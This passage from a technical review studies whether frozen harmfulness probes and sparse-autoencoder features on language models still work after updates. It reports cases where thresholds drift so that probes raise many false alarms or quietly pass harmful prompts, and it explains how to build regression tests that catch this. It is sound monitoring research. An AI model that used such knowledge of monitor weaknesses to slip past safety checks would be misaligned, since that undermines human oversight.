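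The rotation seems to have had little to do with safety. Tsatsos constructed 38 control directions from labels such as whether a prompt starts with "How" or is longer than the median. Distillation rotated most of them by about as much as the safety direction, and it rotated the direction for prompt length more. Distillation may typically rotate directions in these models by 30° to 35°. The study also has little power to detect a relationship between angle and loss, because it included only eight successors, all with rotations between 17° and 35°. Larger rotations could still be harmful.

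### Harm or the appearance of harm

A probe that keeps its AUROC is useful only if it was already detecting harmfulness. To check this, Tsatsos trained a classifier on the text alone, using sequences of three to five characters. It reached an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest, while the probes reached 0.878 to 0.931, so the probes were detecting more than alarming words.

The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank on OR-Bench, where the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the classifier scored 0.640. OR-Bench includes 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful. At their default threshold, the base-model probes flagged 29% to 42% of these prompts, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. After distillation, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmful-sounding prompts, even though the ranking had barely changed.

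The probes may have survived partly because they rely on a prompt's wording, which an update cannot change. Such a probe may be more robust than one that relies on the model's judgement of intent. Tsatsos did not test this. If it is true, the probes stayed stable partly because they were detecting alarming language.

### Which stage of post-training matters

Developers usually post-train a model with supervised fine-tuning, then training on preferences between responses, then reinforcement learning. *Fighting the drift*, an anonymous conference submission from October 2026, tested frozen probes across these stages in OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B and compared them with probes refitted at each stage. According to Shire and Kim's summary, most of the gap between the frozen and refitted probes appeared after supervised fine-tuning.

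Probe directions show a similar pattern. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fitted probes for whether a model treats a prompt as a test, using OLMo checkpoints with 7 and 32 billion weights. The directions after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and in the final reasoning model were nearly identical, with cosines of at least 0.998. Their cosines with the base model's direction were 0.72 (about 44°) for the smaller model and 0.83 (about 34°) for the larger. Tsatsos's results show that such angles do not necessarily mean a frozen probe would fail.

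Shire and Kim tested frozen harmfulness probes on both kinds of update, from base models to instruction-tuned ones and between later stages and releases. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons, but AUROC does not measure whether a fixed threshold still works.

There is less evidence on reinforcement learning. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos applied probes to four models that other researchers had trained from the same base models using only reinforcement learning. AUROC changed by at most 0.002, but the models had hardly changed either, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 between activations on the same prompt before and after training. Tsatsos left these models out of the main study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after its model changes.

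Shire and Kim's comparisons include the final training stages of OLMo-2 and Tulu 3, another open model from the Allen Institute. Both stages use reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, and AUROC was stable across them too. *Decodable In-Context State* followed a version of OLMo-3 through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's accuracy on a recall task fell from 0.59 to 0.51, while the accuracy of refitted probes showed no trend. This indicates that the information was still present, but doesn't show whether a frozen probe would have found it.

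Changes in behaviour support the same conclusion. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on checkable rewards in four models. Reinforcement learning changed measures of safety, factuality and similar qualities by an average of 1.5 percentage points, substantially less than supervised fine-tuning did. None of these results shows how well a frozen probe would work after a longer training run that changes the activations substantially.

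### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers have also tested whether a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of features still works after instruction tuning. The main early result is *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, a 2024 post by Kissane and colleagues. They replaced a chat model's activations with a dictionary's reconstructions and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text remained. Tsatsos notes that on Mistral-7B, a dictionary trained on the base model preserved 98.85% of that ability, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model. But transfer failed on the first version of Gemma 2B. It also failed for a few activation vectors of unusual length, such as those at the start of a text. These were under 1% of the total but caused errors that spread.

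In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on six models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths. They measured the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction misses. Switching from web text to chat text raised this share by about 5%, more than the further 2% to 3% added by then switching from the base model to the chat model.

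Even when reconstruction is good, different features can respond to the same text in the two models. Galichin and colleagues compared the active features on the tokens where the two models' activations differed most, and found that only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both. For the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, they also listed the 64 features in each that responded most strongly to harmful instructions, and only five appeared on both lists. Part of that difference may come from the prompt format, because the base model has no chat template and they had to use a different final token for it.

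A safety classifier that uses particular features could therefore become outdated even if the dictionary as a whole still passes a reconstruction test. Many of the features a developer chose because they responded to harmful prompts in the base model may no longer respond to them in the chat model.

### Why the results disagree

Duan and Tsatsos conflict less than their headline findings suggest. Duan's refusal-compliance probes used XSTest, the same prompts Tsatsos used for training, and were mostly stable, like Tsatsos's probes. The large losses were in Duan's other three properties.

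| Study | Property | Tokens | Update | Result for frozen probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan | Unsafe requests (XSTest) | Final token of the chat prompt | Adapters | Big drops in 8–12% of cells |
| Duan | Harmfulness (WildGuardMix) | Final token of the chat prompt | Adapters | Big drops in about half of cells |
| Duan | Personal data | Final token of the chat prompt | Adapters | Big drops in over 80% of cells |
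| Das and Fioretto | Inappropriate requests for private information | Final token of the prompt | Base to instruction-tuned | Accuracy fell at most layers |
| Tsatsos | Unsafe requests (XSTest) | Average of the last eight, raw text | Base to distilled or instruction-tuned | AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 |
| Shire and Kim | Harmfulness (WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0) | Average over the prompt | Post-training stages and new releases | AUROC changed by at most 0.006 |

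These studies differ in several ways at once, so the following explanations are hypotheses.

The property a probe detects may partly explain whether it still works after an update. Privacy probes did badly in both studies that tested them. The studies by Das and Fioretto and by Shire and Kim used the same update, from Qwen2.5-7B to its instruction-tuned version, and only the privacy probes did badly. An exploratory post by Maruyama and Pace weakly supports this explanation. They found that in OLMo 3 7B, the direction for privacy violations was further from the general direction for harm than those of most other categories, such as violence and financial crime. But the property cannot explain everything, because the studies by Duan and by Shire and Kim both tested harmfulness on WildGuardMix and got very different results.

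**Token position.** The studies that used the final token found losses in probe performance, and the studies that averaged over several tokens did not. In a chat-formatted prompt, the final token usually belongs to the standard text that opens the model's turn, and the model uses its activations there to start the response. Fine-tuning trains the response, so it may change the activations at that position more than those within the user's text. The most direct evidence is from *Represented but misread* (2026), which tested probes for a text's authorship in six model families. The probes changed little between base and post-trained versions at positions within the text, but transferred only partly at the last position.

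Duan also tested probes on the model's responses in 12 cells. Their AUROC fell by 0.08, compared with 0.03 for the prompt-side probes. Duan concludes that the losses are not limited to the end of the prompt. But the result fits the token-position hypothesis equally well, because fine-tuning also directly trains positions in the response. Duan's refusal-compliance probes are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, since they used the final token and mostly still worked.

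**Narrow adapters.** Two of Duan's three LoRA adapters taught a single kind of behaviour, while developers usually train a general-purpose chat model on a broad mixture. Narrow training may change activations even on unrelated prompts, but this would lower AUROC only if the change differed between prompts. In Duan's smaller grid, harmfulness probes lost only 0.017 AUROC under the privacy adapter and degraded mainly under safety-related updates, which suggests that the content of the training matters. However, privacy probes lost a similar amount under all three adapters.

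Logistic regression includes a regularisation penalty that keeps the weights w small. With thousands of coordinates and a few hundred examples, many choices of w separate the training prompts perfectly, and a weak penalty allows w to depend on coordinates that barely vary and that an update can easily disturb. Shire and Kim used a penalty hundreds of times stronger than the default in the software library scikit-learn. Tsatsos used the default and still found little loss in performance. Duan does not state the setting, but if it was also the default, regularisation cannot explain why Duan's and Tsatsos's results differ.

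Duan used six fixed layers and counted each one where the original probe passed the 0.75 criterion. Tsatsos chose the layer that worked best on the original model, as did Shire and Kim. This difference in layer choice probably explains little of the gap, because Tsatsos also tried a simpler probe at every layer of every model, and the largest loss was 0.03.

Testing token-averaged probes on Duan's adapters and final-token probes on Tsatsos's successors would separate the effect of token position from the effect of the update. For now, a developer who trains narrow adapters and takes activations from the final token of a chat prompt has little reason to expect the stability that Tsatsos found, because Duan found the losses under these conditions.

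## Experiments on whether a frozen threshold still holds

Duan and Tsatsos mostly measured how well frozen probes rank prompts. Shire and Kim froze a probe and its threshold, swapped the underlying model for a later public version, and counted how many harmless and harmful prompts the probe then flagged at the old threshold.

### Eighteen comparisons

The study covers 16 updates in two phases. The first phase has seven updates of base models. Six go from a base model to its developer's instruction-tuned version, and one goes from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B. Shire and Kim tested all seven on Aegis 2.0, a public moderation dataset, and repeated two on WildGuardMix, which makes nine comparisons. The second phase has nine updates, of which four are new releases of instruction-tuned models and five are single steps of post-training. They tested all nine on WildGuardMix.

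For each comparison, they set the threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate on harmless prompts with the old model, then measured the rate on other harmless prompts with both the old and new models. Because this threshold depends on a few high-scoring prompts, they repeated the test over 1,000 random re-splits of the harmless prompts, with five separately fitted probes, and averaged the results.

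Shire and Kim's main measure is the false-positive rate after the update divided by the rate before it. If the ratio is 2 or more, the component "fails closed", meaning it flags at least twice as many harmless prompts as before. If the ratio is 0.5 or less, it "fails open", meaning it is more permissive than the developer intended. They set these cutoffs after seeing their first scores, so the counts below describe the data and do not test a prediction.

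| Phase | Update | Ratio, 1% target | Ratio, 5% target | Detection at the 1% threshold | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct (Aegis) | 17.38 | 5.17 | 39.6% → 79.1% | −0.006 |
| 1 | The same (WildGuardMix) | 9.52 | 3.48 | 71.3% → 89.4% | −0.004 |
| 1 | Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.78 | 2.96 | 41.3% → 68.1% | +0.001 |
| 1 | Llama-3-8B, base to instruct (Aegis) | 2.40 | 1.78 | 42.0% → 54.1% | +0.005 |
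| 1 | The same (WildGuardMix) | 2.08 | 1.56 | 69.6% → 79.8% | +0.005 |
| 1 | Llama-3.1-8B, base to instruct | 2.15 | 1.83 | 41.1% → 53.5% | +0.004 |
| 1 | Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.58 | 1.23 | 37.1% → 42.7% | +0.004 |
| 1 | OLMo-2-7B, base to instruct | 3.15 | 2.11 | 38.0% → 57.0% | +0.004 |
| 1 | Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.22 | 1.80 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.000 |
| 2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 73.8% → 36.5% | −0.004 |
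| 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1 | 2.25 | 1.64 | 77.3% → 83.9% | −0.001 |
| 2 | Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5 | 1.03 | 0.70 | 74.3% → 69.7% | −0.004 |
| 2 | Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.17 | 1.18 | 73.2% → 74.1% | −0.001 |
| 2 | OLMo-2-7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.87 | 3.70 | 71.0% → 89.8% | +0.003 |
| 2 | OLMo-2-7B, then preference training | 1.05 | 1.01 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.000 |
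| 2 | OLMo-2-7B, then reinforcement learning | 1.06 | 1.05 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.000 |
| 2 | Tulu 3 8B, preference training | 0.78 | 0.63 | 82.5% → 77.8% | −0.001 |
| 2 | Tulu 3 8B, then reinforcement learning | 0.91 | 0.90 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.000 |

At the 1% target, the threshold failed closed in eight of the nine first-phase comparisons. In the second phase, it failed closed in two of nine and failed open in one. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058, and none of the 18 frozen probes had become outdated by Duan's criteria. In all ten comparisons that failed closed, detection rose along with false positives, so the frozen threshold produced more false alarms but did not miss more attacks.

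Some of these failures are marginal. When the threshold is set on 1,000 harmless prompts, chance alone makes the false-positive rate vary by about 0.3 percentage points around a 1% target. Four of the ten comparisons that failed closed, all on Llama models, had ratios close enough to 2 that many re-splits fell below the cutoff. Shire and Kim also applied a stricter test to the seven Aegis comparisons, checking whether the threshold missed its target by clearly more after the update than before. At the 1% target, it did so only for Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

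At a looser threshold, the false-alarm rate changed less in relative terms, as one would expect from the steepness of a distribution's tail. At a 5% target, five of the 18 comparisons failed closed and one failed open. This does not make a looser threshold safer, because the absolute change can still be larger. From Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio was 3.2 at the 1% target and 1.8 at the 5% target, but there were roughly 2 extra false alarms per 100 harmless prompts at 1% and roughly 4 at 5%. The stricter test also found damage in six of the seven Aegis comparisons at 5%, against two at 1%. Shire and Kim found that the smaller chance variation at 5% does not account for this difference, and they do not know why the two tests diverge.

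The failures occurred across many layers, so an unlucky choice of layer does not explain them. In the first phase, Shire and Kim repeated the measurement at every second layer, 156 combinations in all, and the false-positive rate at least doubled or halved in about 103 of them. This happened at about 16 of 17 layers for Mistral-7B on Aegis, and at about 3 of 15 for Qwen2.5-7B, the only first-phase model whose threshold held at the selected layer. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network gave much the same result, with the threshold failing closed in seven of the nine comparisons.

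### The two extreme cases

The largest increase in false positives came from replacing Mistral-7B v0.1 with its instruct version. On Aegis, the false-positive rate at the old threshold rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio in the table is 17.4, not 15, because it averages the ratios of the individual re-splits.) On a service with a million harmless requests a day, false alarms would rise from about 10,000 to 151,000. AUROC fell only from 0.9170 to 0.9112, a change that few people would investigate.

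The same update raised the scores of harmless and harmful prompts alike, so detection at the frozen threshold doubled, from 39.6% to 79.1%. The probe had not become better at its task. When Shire and Kim moved the threshold to bring false positives back to 1%, it detected 35.1% of harmful prompts, slightly fewer than before the update.

The update from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 had the opposite effect, reducing the false-positive rate to about one-eighteenth of its previous level and detection from 73.8% to 36.5%. These changes are close to those in the worked example with normal scores, where a common shift of −1 reduced detection from 75% to 37%. AUROC fell from 0.9776 to 0.9733.

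A fall in AUROC of about half a point (on a scale of 0 to 100) accompanied a fifteenfold rise in false alarms in one model and the loss of half the detections in another. A developer looking only at AUROC could not have known which of the two had happened, or that anything had. The developer is less likely to notice the loss of detections, the fail-open case, which lets more than six in ten harmful prompts past the probe.

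### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

An average false-positive rate over all harmless prompts can also hide a larger increase on some of them. Shire and Kim ran the frozen components on the 250 safe prompts of XSTest, which contain alarming words, as in a question about killing a Python process. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the false-positive rate on ordinary harmless prompts rose by only 17%, well within the limits for a threshold that still holds, but the component flagged XSTest's safe prompts 2.2 times as often as before.

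In the extreme cases, the flag rate on these prompts moved in the same direction as the overall rate. The share of safe XSTest prompts flagged at one middle layer rose from 5% on the base version of Mistral-7B to 48% on the instruct version. The component flagged safe prompts about a quarter as often on Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 as on v0.1, but the share of unsafe XSTest prompts it flagged also fell, from 47% to 16%.

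Tsatsos found independent evidence of the same problem. Distillation increased false alarms on harmful-sounding prompts, although ranking barely changed. Tsatsos used the probe's default threshold rather than one set for a target rate. A threshold can also fail without an update. In the same study, a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, because the probes gave those prompts lower scores. A threshold is therefore specific to a population of prompts as well as to a model. If a developer's traffic and model change at the same time, it will be hard to tell which one caused a failure.

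### A shift and a change of spread

Shire and Kim next asked how simple a description of the score changes could account for the new false-positive rates. Their "two-moment" model uses only two facts about the harmless prompts' scores, the mean and the standard deviation (a distribution's first two moments). Let these be μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it. The model takes each harmless prompt's old score s and replaces it with

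modelled score = μ₁ + (s − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

In the model, a prompt that scored two standard deviations above the old mean scores two standard deviations above the new one. The model then counts how many of these scores reach the unchanged threshold T. It keeps the old distribution's shape, so it does not assume that scores are normally distributed.

Suppose harmless scores had a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 2 before the update, and a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 2.5 after it, with T fixed at 0. Solving the formula for s shows that every prompt with an old score of at least −1.8 now reaches T, so the update has in effect lowered the threshold from 0 to −1.8. If the scores are normally distributed, the false-positive rate rises from 0.6% to 5.5%. It would have risen only to 2.3% if the mean alone had shifted, so more than half of the increase comes from the wider spread.

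Shire and Kim developed the predictive model on the first phase, where its predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 88.5% of the 156 combinations of AI model and layer. For the second phase, they recorded their predictions in a dated repository entry before any evaluation scores existed. They then tested the nine updates at seven layers each, for 63 combinations. The predictions were within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of these, compared with 73.0% for a version of the predictive model that allows only a shift.

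Those two percentages overstate how well both versions predict, because a model that always predicted "no change" would have been right in 41 of the 63 combinations (65%), where the false-positive rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5. The other 22 combinations, where the rate changed by at least that much, are more informative. In those, the two-moment model came close in 77% and the shift alone in 41%. In the first phase, which had 120 such combinations, the figures were 86% and 27%. The change in spread is therefore an important part of how real updates affect scores.

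The model can explain a change but not forecast one, because it needs scores from the updated model. It also seems to be less reliable when scores fall. When Shire and Kim shifted all scores up or down by known amounts, the model's predictions came within a factor of 1.5 in only 66% of cases. Every miss involved a downward shift, the direction in which a component fails open.

Still, the good fit helps explain why AUROC barely changed. Harmless scores mostly shifted together, keeping the shape of their distribution, and the detection rate changed in the same direction, so harmful scores must have shifted with them. New probes fitted to the updated models support this. Across 16 sets of layers, their AUROC differed from that of the original probes by a median of only +0.002. The updates shifted both classes' scores relative to the frozen threshold but left the classes about as separable as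 before.

### Fine-tuning on safety data

Public releases differ in too many ways to show what kind of training moves a threshold. Shire and Kim therefore trained their own LoRA adapters on Mistral-7B v0.1, using identical settings and three datasets. Alpaca contains general instructions, while HH-harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF contain conversations and answers collected to make models safer. They measured each adapter after 25, 100 and 400 training steps (roughly 400, 1,600 and 6,400 examples).

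The two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-harmless, moved the threshold much more than Alpaca did. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate typically missed its 1% target by a factor of 1.6 with Alpaca, 10 with PKU-SafeRLHF and 14 with HH-harmless, averaged over the layers. After 100 steps, the factors were 1.4, 4.6 and 6.7.

The w·δ term in the earlier algebra explains this geometrically. The table gives the size of the average shift of harmless prompts at one layer, in standardised units, and the cosine of the angle between that shift and the probe direction w. Multiplying the two gives the part of the shift that affects the probe's score.

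| Training data | Steps | Length of the shift | Cosine with w | Shift along w | Change in detection (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 25 | 28.9 | −0.001 | −0.04 | +3.9 |
| Alpaca | 100 | 17.5 | −0.001 | −0.02 | +3.4 |
| Alpaca | 400 | 16.1 | −0.003 | −0.05 | +2.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 25 | 51.2 | 0.041 | 2.1 | +27.4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 100 | 22.3 | 0.035 | 0.8 | +10.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 400 | 25.1 | 0.046 | 1.2 | +19.0 |
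| HH-harmless | 25 | 59.0 | 0.059 | 3.5 | +37.5 |
| HH-harmless | 100 | 27.2 | 0.049 | 1.3 | +22.0 |
| HH-harmless | 400 | 23.3 | 0.057 | 1.3 | +21.3 |

All nine shifts are nearly perpendicular to w (a cosine of 0.05 corresponds to an angle of 87°), but they are long enough that even a small component along w moves the scores considerably. For random directions in this space, about 97.5% of cosines are below 0.035 in absolute value. Alpaca's cosines are well inside that range, while those of the safety datasets are at its edge or beyond it. Shire and Kim interpret this as safety training moving harmless prompts towards the side that the probe treats as harmful, though they do not claim to have demonstrated that cause. Their interpretation fits the six safety runs, which rank in the same order by shift along w as by change in detection.

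For all three datasets, the error was largest after 25 training steps, although Shire and Kim had predicted that it would grow with the number of steps. The shift in the activations was also largest then, so the adapters seem to have overshot early and then partly reversed the shift. Developers therefore need to do the check even after a short fine-tuning run.

The experiments have two weaknesses. Each dataset had only one training run, so it is unknown how much the results would vary with another random seed. Some HH-harmless conversations also contained prompts from the evaluation set, 763 of them by step 400. HH-harmless still did more damage than Alpaca after Shire and Kim removed the affected prompts, and PKU-SafeRLHF did not have this problem.

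Ranking was also less stable here than in the public releases. In the HH-harmless run at 25 steps, AUROC fell by as much as 0.047, just short of Duan's 0.05 cutoff for a big drop. The median fall over the nine runs was about 0.009, compared with 0.037 for Duan's LoRA adapters. The two studies differ in model, data and task, so the reason for this difference is not yet known.

### What the design cannot separate

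Thresholds failed in eight of nine cases in the first phase and three of nine in the second. This difference does not establish that turning a base model into a chat model breaks a threshold, because the phases differ in other ways too. In the first, Shire and Kim gave every model the bare text of the prompt and averaged the activations over all tokens. In the second, they put prompts for instruction-tuned models into each model's chat template and averaged over the user's message only. The first phase therefore tests chat models on a format they would rarely receive in use. Shire and Kim also selected the second phase's updates by a registered rule, but had written no selection rule in advance for the first.

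The chat template may explain both fail-closed results in the second phase. From Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1, the new template adds a block of system text. From the OLMo-2 base model to its fine-tuned version, the input changes from bare text to a chat format. But failures can also occur without a change of format. In the first phase, the ratio was still 3.2 between the base versions of Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, which received identical text, and it was 3.1 between the base and instruct versions of OLMo-2.

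Configuration changes may also explain the lost detections. Five of the 16 updates changed the model's settings as well as its weights, including the only update that failed open. However, the base models Mistral-7B v0.1 and v0.2 differ in the same two settings as their instruct versions (position encoding and the reach of attention), and the ratio between them was 1.01 in a comparison outside the main 18. Those two settings alone probably do not explain the lost detections, although that comparison used a different dataset, a different layer and no chat template.

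Shire and Kim largely ruled out hardware as an explanation. They ran identical Mistral weights on two types of graphics processor, and the false-positive rate differed by less than 0.3% of its value at every layer.

The choice of tokens also affects whether a component fails open or closed. When Shire and Kim repeated the second phase with probes on the last token of the templated prompt, no comparison failed closed and three failed open: Mistral again, Llama-3 to Llama-3.1, and Qwen2 to Qwen2.5. This version also used newly selected layers, so the tokens may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, the single fail-open case in the main results is a poor basis for estimating how often updates make a component too permissive.

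*The Base Case*, an anonymous submission from October 2026, also supports the idea that the kind of update matters. It tested probes across the training stages of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B with a threshold set for 5% false positives. Shire and Kim report that it also found that rankings held while the threshold drifted, and that updates to an already post-trained model moved the threshold less than updates to a base model. The four later training steps of OLMo-2 and Tulu 3 in the table fit that pattern, with ratios from 0.78 to 1.06.

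Shire and Kim tested only models with public weights and at most 9 billion parameters. How far the thresholds of much larger models move is an open question.

### Compression

Shire and Kim did not test compressed models, but they summarise two findings from a paper that did, *Frozen Input-Harm Probes Under Compression*, another anonymous submission from October 2026. In the finding about the threshold, a frozen probe flagged fewer prompts at its fixed threshold after "2:4" pruning, which sets two of every four weights to zero. When the researchers re-centred the probe's inputs on the compressed model's average activations, they recovered most of the lost detection at the main layers tested, which suggests that a shared shift in the activations had caused much of the loss.

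A compressed model can also refuse fewer harmful requests even when the probe's AUROC stays intact. The probe measures whether the activations still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. To refuse, the model must also act on that distinction, and compression can damage its ability to do so without affecting the distinction itself. Compressing a model could therefore remove both some of its refusals and some of the probe's flags without changing the AUROC.

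## Regression tests: what to re-measure and how many examples it takes

A developer can check whether an update has damaged a frozen probe by running the same stored prompts through the old and new models and comparing the probe's scores. Software engineers call this a regression test, where a regression is something that worked before an update and fails after it. Before the update arrives, the developer needs harmless prompts, harmful prompts labelled by category, the probe's score for each prompt on the old model, and written limits on how much the results may change. The limits are set in advance because someone who sets them after seeing the results will be tempted to accept whatever the test shows.

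The prompts should go through the chat template and system text that the new model will use in production, because both can change the scores. The harmless prompts should also differ from those used to set the threshold. A threshold chosen to flag 1% of a set of harmless prompts on the old model will always flag 1% of that set on that model, even if its rate on other harmless prompts is different.

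### What to compare

| Comparison | Prompts needed | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate at the frozen threshold | Harmless | Extra false alarms, or a general fall in scores |
| Detection rate for each harm category | Labelled harmful | Missed attacks, including losses confined to one category |
| Individual decisions that changed, counted in each direction | Both | Changes that cancel out in the totals |

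Individual decisions matter because the total can stay the same when the decisions change. Suppose the probe catches 740 of 1,000 harmful prompts both before and after an update. It may now miss 80 prompts it used to catch, possibly all about the same kind of weapon, and catch 80 others instead.

The direction of the changes also helps diagnose the problem. If an update raises every score by the same amount, some prompts cross the threshold upwards and none cross downwards. If many prompts cross in each direction, the update has reordered them, and a new threshold cannot undo that.

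### Negative flips

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define a negative flip as an example that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. They compared two copies of an image classifier, ResNet-152, trained from different random starting points. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those differences were negative flips, replacing one copy with the other would cause new errors on 5.2% of images without changing accuracy. Moving from AlexNet, an early and much less accurate image classifier, to ResNet-152 still produced negative flips on about 3% of images.

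Their remedy, published at a computer-vision conference in 2021, adds a penalty to the new model's training for departing from the old model's outputs. The penalty for each example has the weight

α + β × (1 if the old model was right, 0 if it was wrong)

so it pulls hardest towards the old model where the old model was right. In one experiment this cut negative flips from 6.4% of images to 2.4%, while the new model's error rate went from 30.3% to 30.5%. The method requires control over the new model's training. It also preserves outputs, so it would not necessarily keep the activations where a probe expects them.

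Researchers later applied the idea to language models, and *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extended it to updates that make a model less robust to attack.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured negative flips in public releases of language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The move from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1 lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, by only 0.6 points. But the new model gave wrong answers to 277 of the 951 questions the old one had answered correctly. That is 29.1% of those questions, or 9.2% if divided by all examples, as Yan and colleagues do. From Mistral v0.2 to v0.3, accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose by 1.8 points, but the new model failed 55.2% of the questions the old one had answered correctly.

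Some of these flips are lucky guesses that did not repeat. On the multiple-choice exams, the flips were concentrated among questions where the old model had low confidence. Similarly, prompts that score near a probe's threshold flip most easily, so a developer should record both the number of flips and how far each flipped score moved. The percentages do not carry over to probes, because Sheng and Lu studied the models' answers.

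No signal they tested was the best predictor of flips across all tasks and updates. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence predicted flips with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85, but only among questions the old model had answered correctly. Identifying those questions requires labels, and without them the AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63.

### Regression tests for language-model applications

Developers of applications built on language models have adopted similar tests. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes automatically running a frozen set of cases, drawn from core workflows and past failures, whenever the model version, the prompt templates or the document collection changes. The new outputs may differ from the old ones, but they must not have new factual errors, weaker refusals or more leaks of sensitive data.

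*Prompt Migration* (2025) reports test results for Tursio, an enterprise search application. Every test passed with GPT-4-32k, but only 98% passed with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview. Those failures were enough to break the automated release process.

In a small manual study, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) compared versions of Claude by category of risk. Database and login functions stayed stable, while tasks that required structured data often regressed. An overall score would have hidden this difference. One database function passed every test one day and failed one the next, although the model was nominally the same. The paper suggests an unannounced infrastructure change, but random variation between generations could also explain it. Probes largely avoid this ambiguity because they involve no random sampling. If a probe's decision on a stored prompt changes, the model or its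 input format has almost certainly changed, unless the score was already very close to the threshold.

A developer who rolls back a model should run the regression test again, especially if the probe or its threshold has changed in the meantime. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested six families of language models as judges of search results. Newer versions got some judgements wrong that older versions had got right, even where overall scores improved, and going back to the older version could introduce more of these errors than the upgrade had.

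### How many harmless prompts

Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a simple rule for the number of harmless examples. If the true false-positive rate is p and the developer tests n independent harmless prompts, the measured rate will be within about

2 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

of p 95% of the time. For a small p, the factor 1 − p is close to 1, so the margin is about 2√(p/n). Suppose the developer wants a margin of at most r × p, where r is the acceptable relative error. Setting 2√(p/n) equal to rp and solving for n gives

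n ≈ 4/(r²p)

To measure a 1% rate to within a quarter of its value (0.75% to 1.25%), a developer needs 4/(0.25² × 0.01) = 6,400 harmless prompts. A 0.1% rate takes 64,000.

| False-positive rate | Within half its value | Within a quarter | Within a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 160 | 640 | 4,000 |
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.01% | 160,000 | 640,000 | 4 million |

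The precision depends on the number of false alarms in the sample. Multiplying both sides of the rule by p gives np ≈ 4/r², where np is the expected number of false alarms. Estimating the rate to within 25% of its value therefore takes about 64 false alarms, whatever the rate is. A test with 1,000 prompts and a 1% rate produces about ten, which is only enough to estimate the rate to within 63% of its value.

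Even a large test set can contain few false alarms. Berlin set a credit-card fraud detector's threshold to target a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. Of 139,315 legitimate transactions, 13 reached the threshold, giving a 95% interval of 0.005% to 0.016% for the true rate. With counts this small, Berlin advises using an exact binomial interval rather than an approximate one.

The rule also assumes that the prompts are independent and resemble production traffic. Ten paraphrases of one question provide little more information than the question alone.

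Detecting a change takes fewer prompts than measuring a rate precisely, because the developer can score the same prompts twice. Suppose the probe flags 10 of 1,000 harmless prompts before an update and 20 after it. If these were two separate samples, chance could plausibly explain the difference. But if they are the same 1,000 prompts, and the probe still flags the original ten along with ten new ones, then all ten changed decisions went the same way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all ten would go the same way only 2 × (1/2)¹⁰ of the time, or about 0.2%. This comparison is McNemar's test. A thousand prompts can therefore be enough to detect that a 1% rate has doubled, although measuring the new rate precisely takes several thousand.

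### How many harmful prompts

For detection, the number depends on the smallest fall that the developer wants to notice. Suppose the detection rate is p₁ before the update and p₂ after it. If the developer uses a separate sample for each model, the standard formula for the size of each sample is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size. For a fall from 74% to 64%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4228 / 0.01, or about 330 harmful prompts per model.

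Scoring the same prompts through both models usually reduces the number. Let b be the share of prompts that the probe caught before the update and misses after it, and c the share that it missed before and catches now. The formula becomes

n = [1.96√(b + c) + 0.84√(b + c − (b − c)²)]² / (b − c)²

| Newly missed (b) | Newly caught (c) | Harmful prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | About 75 |
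| 15% | 5% | About 155 |
| 20% | 10% | About 235 |

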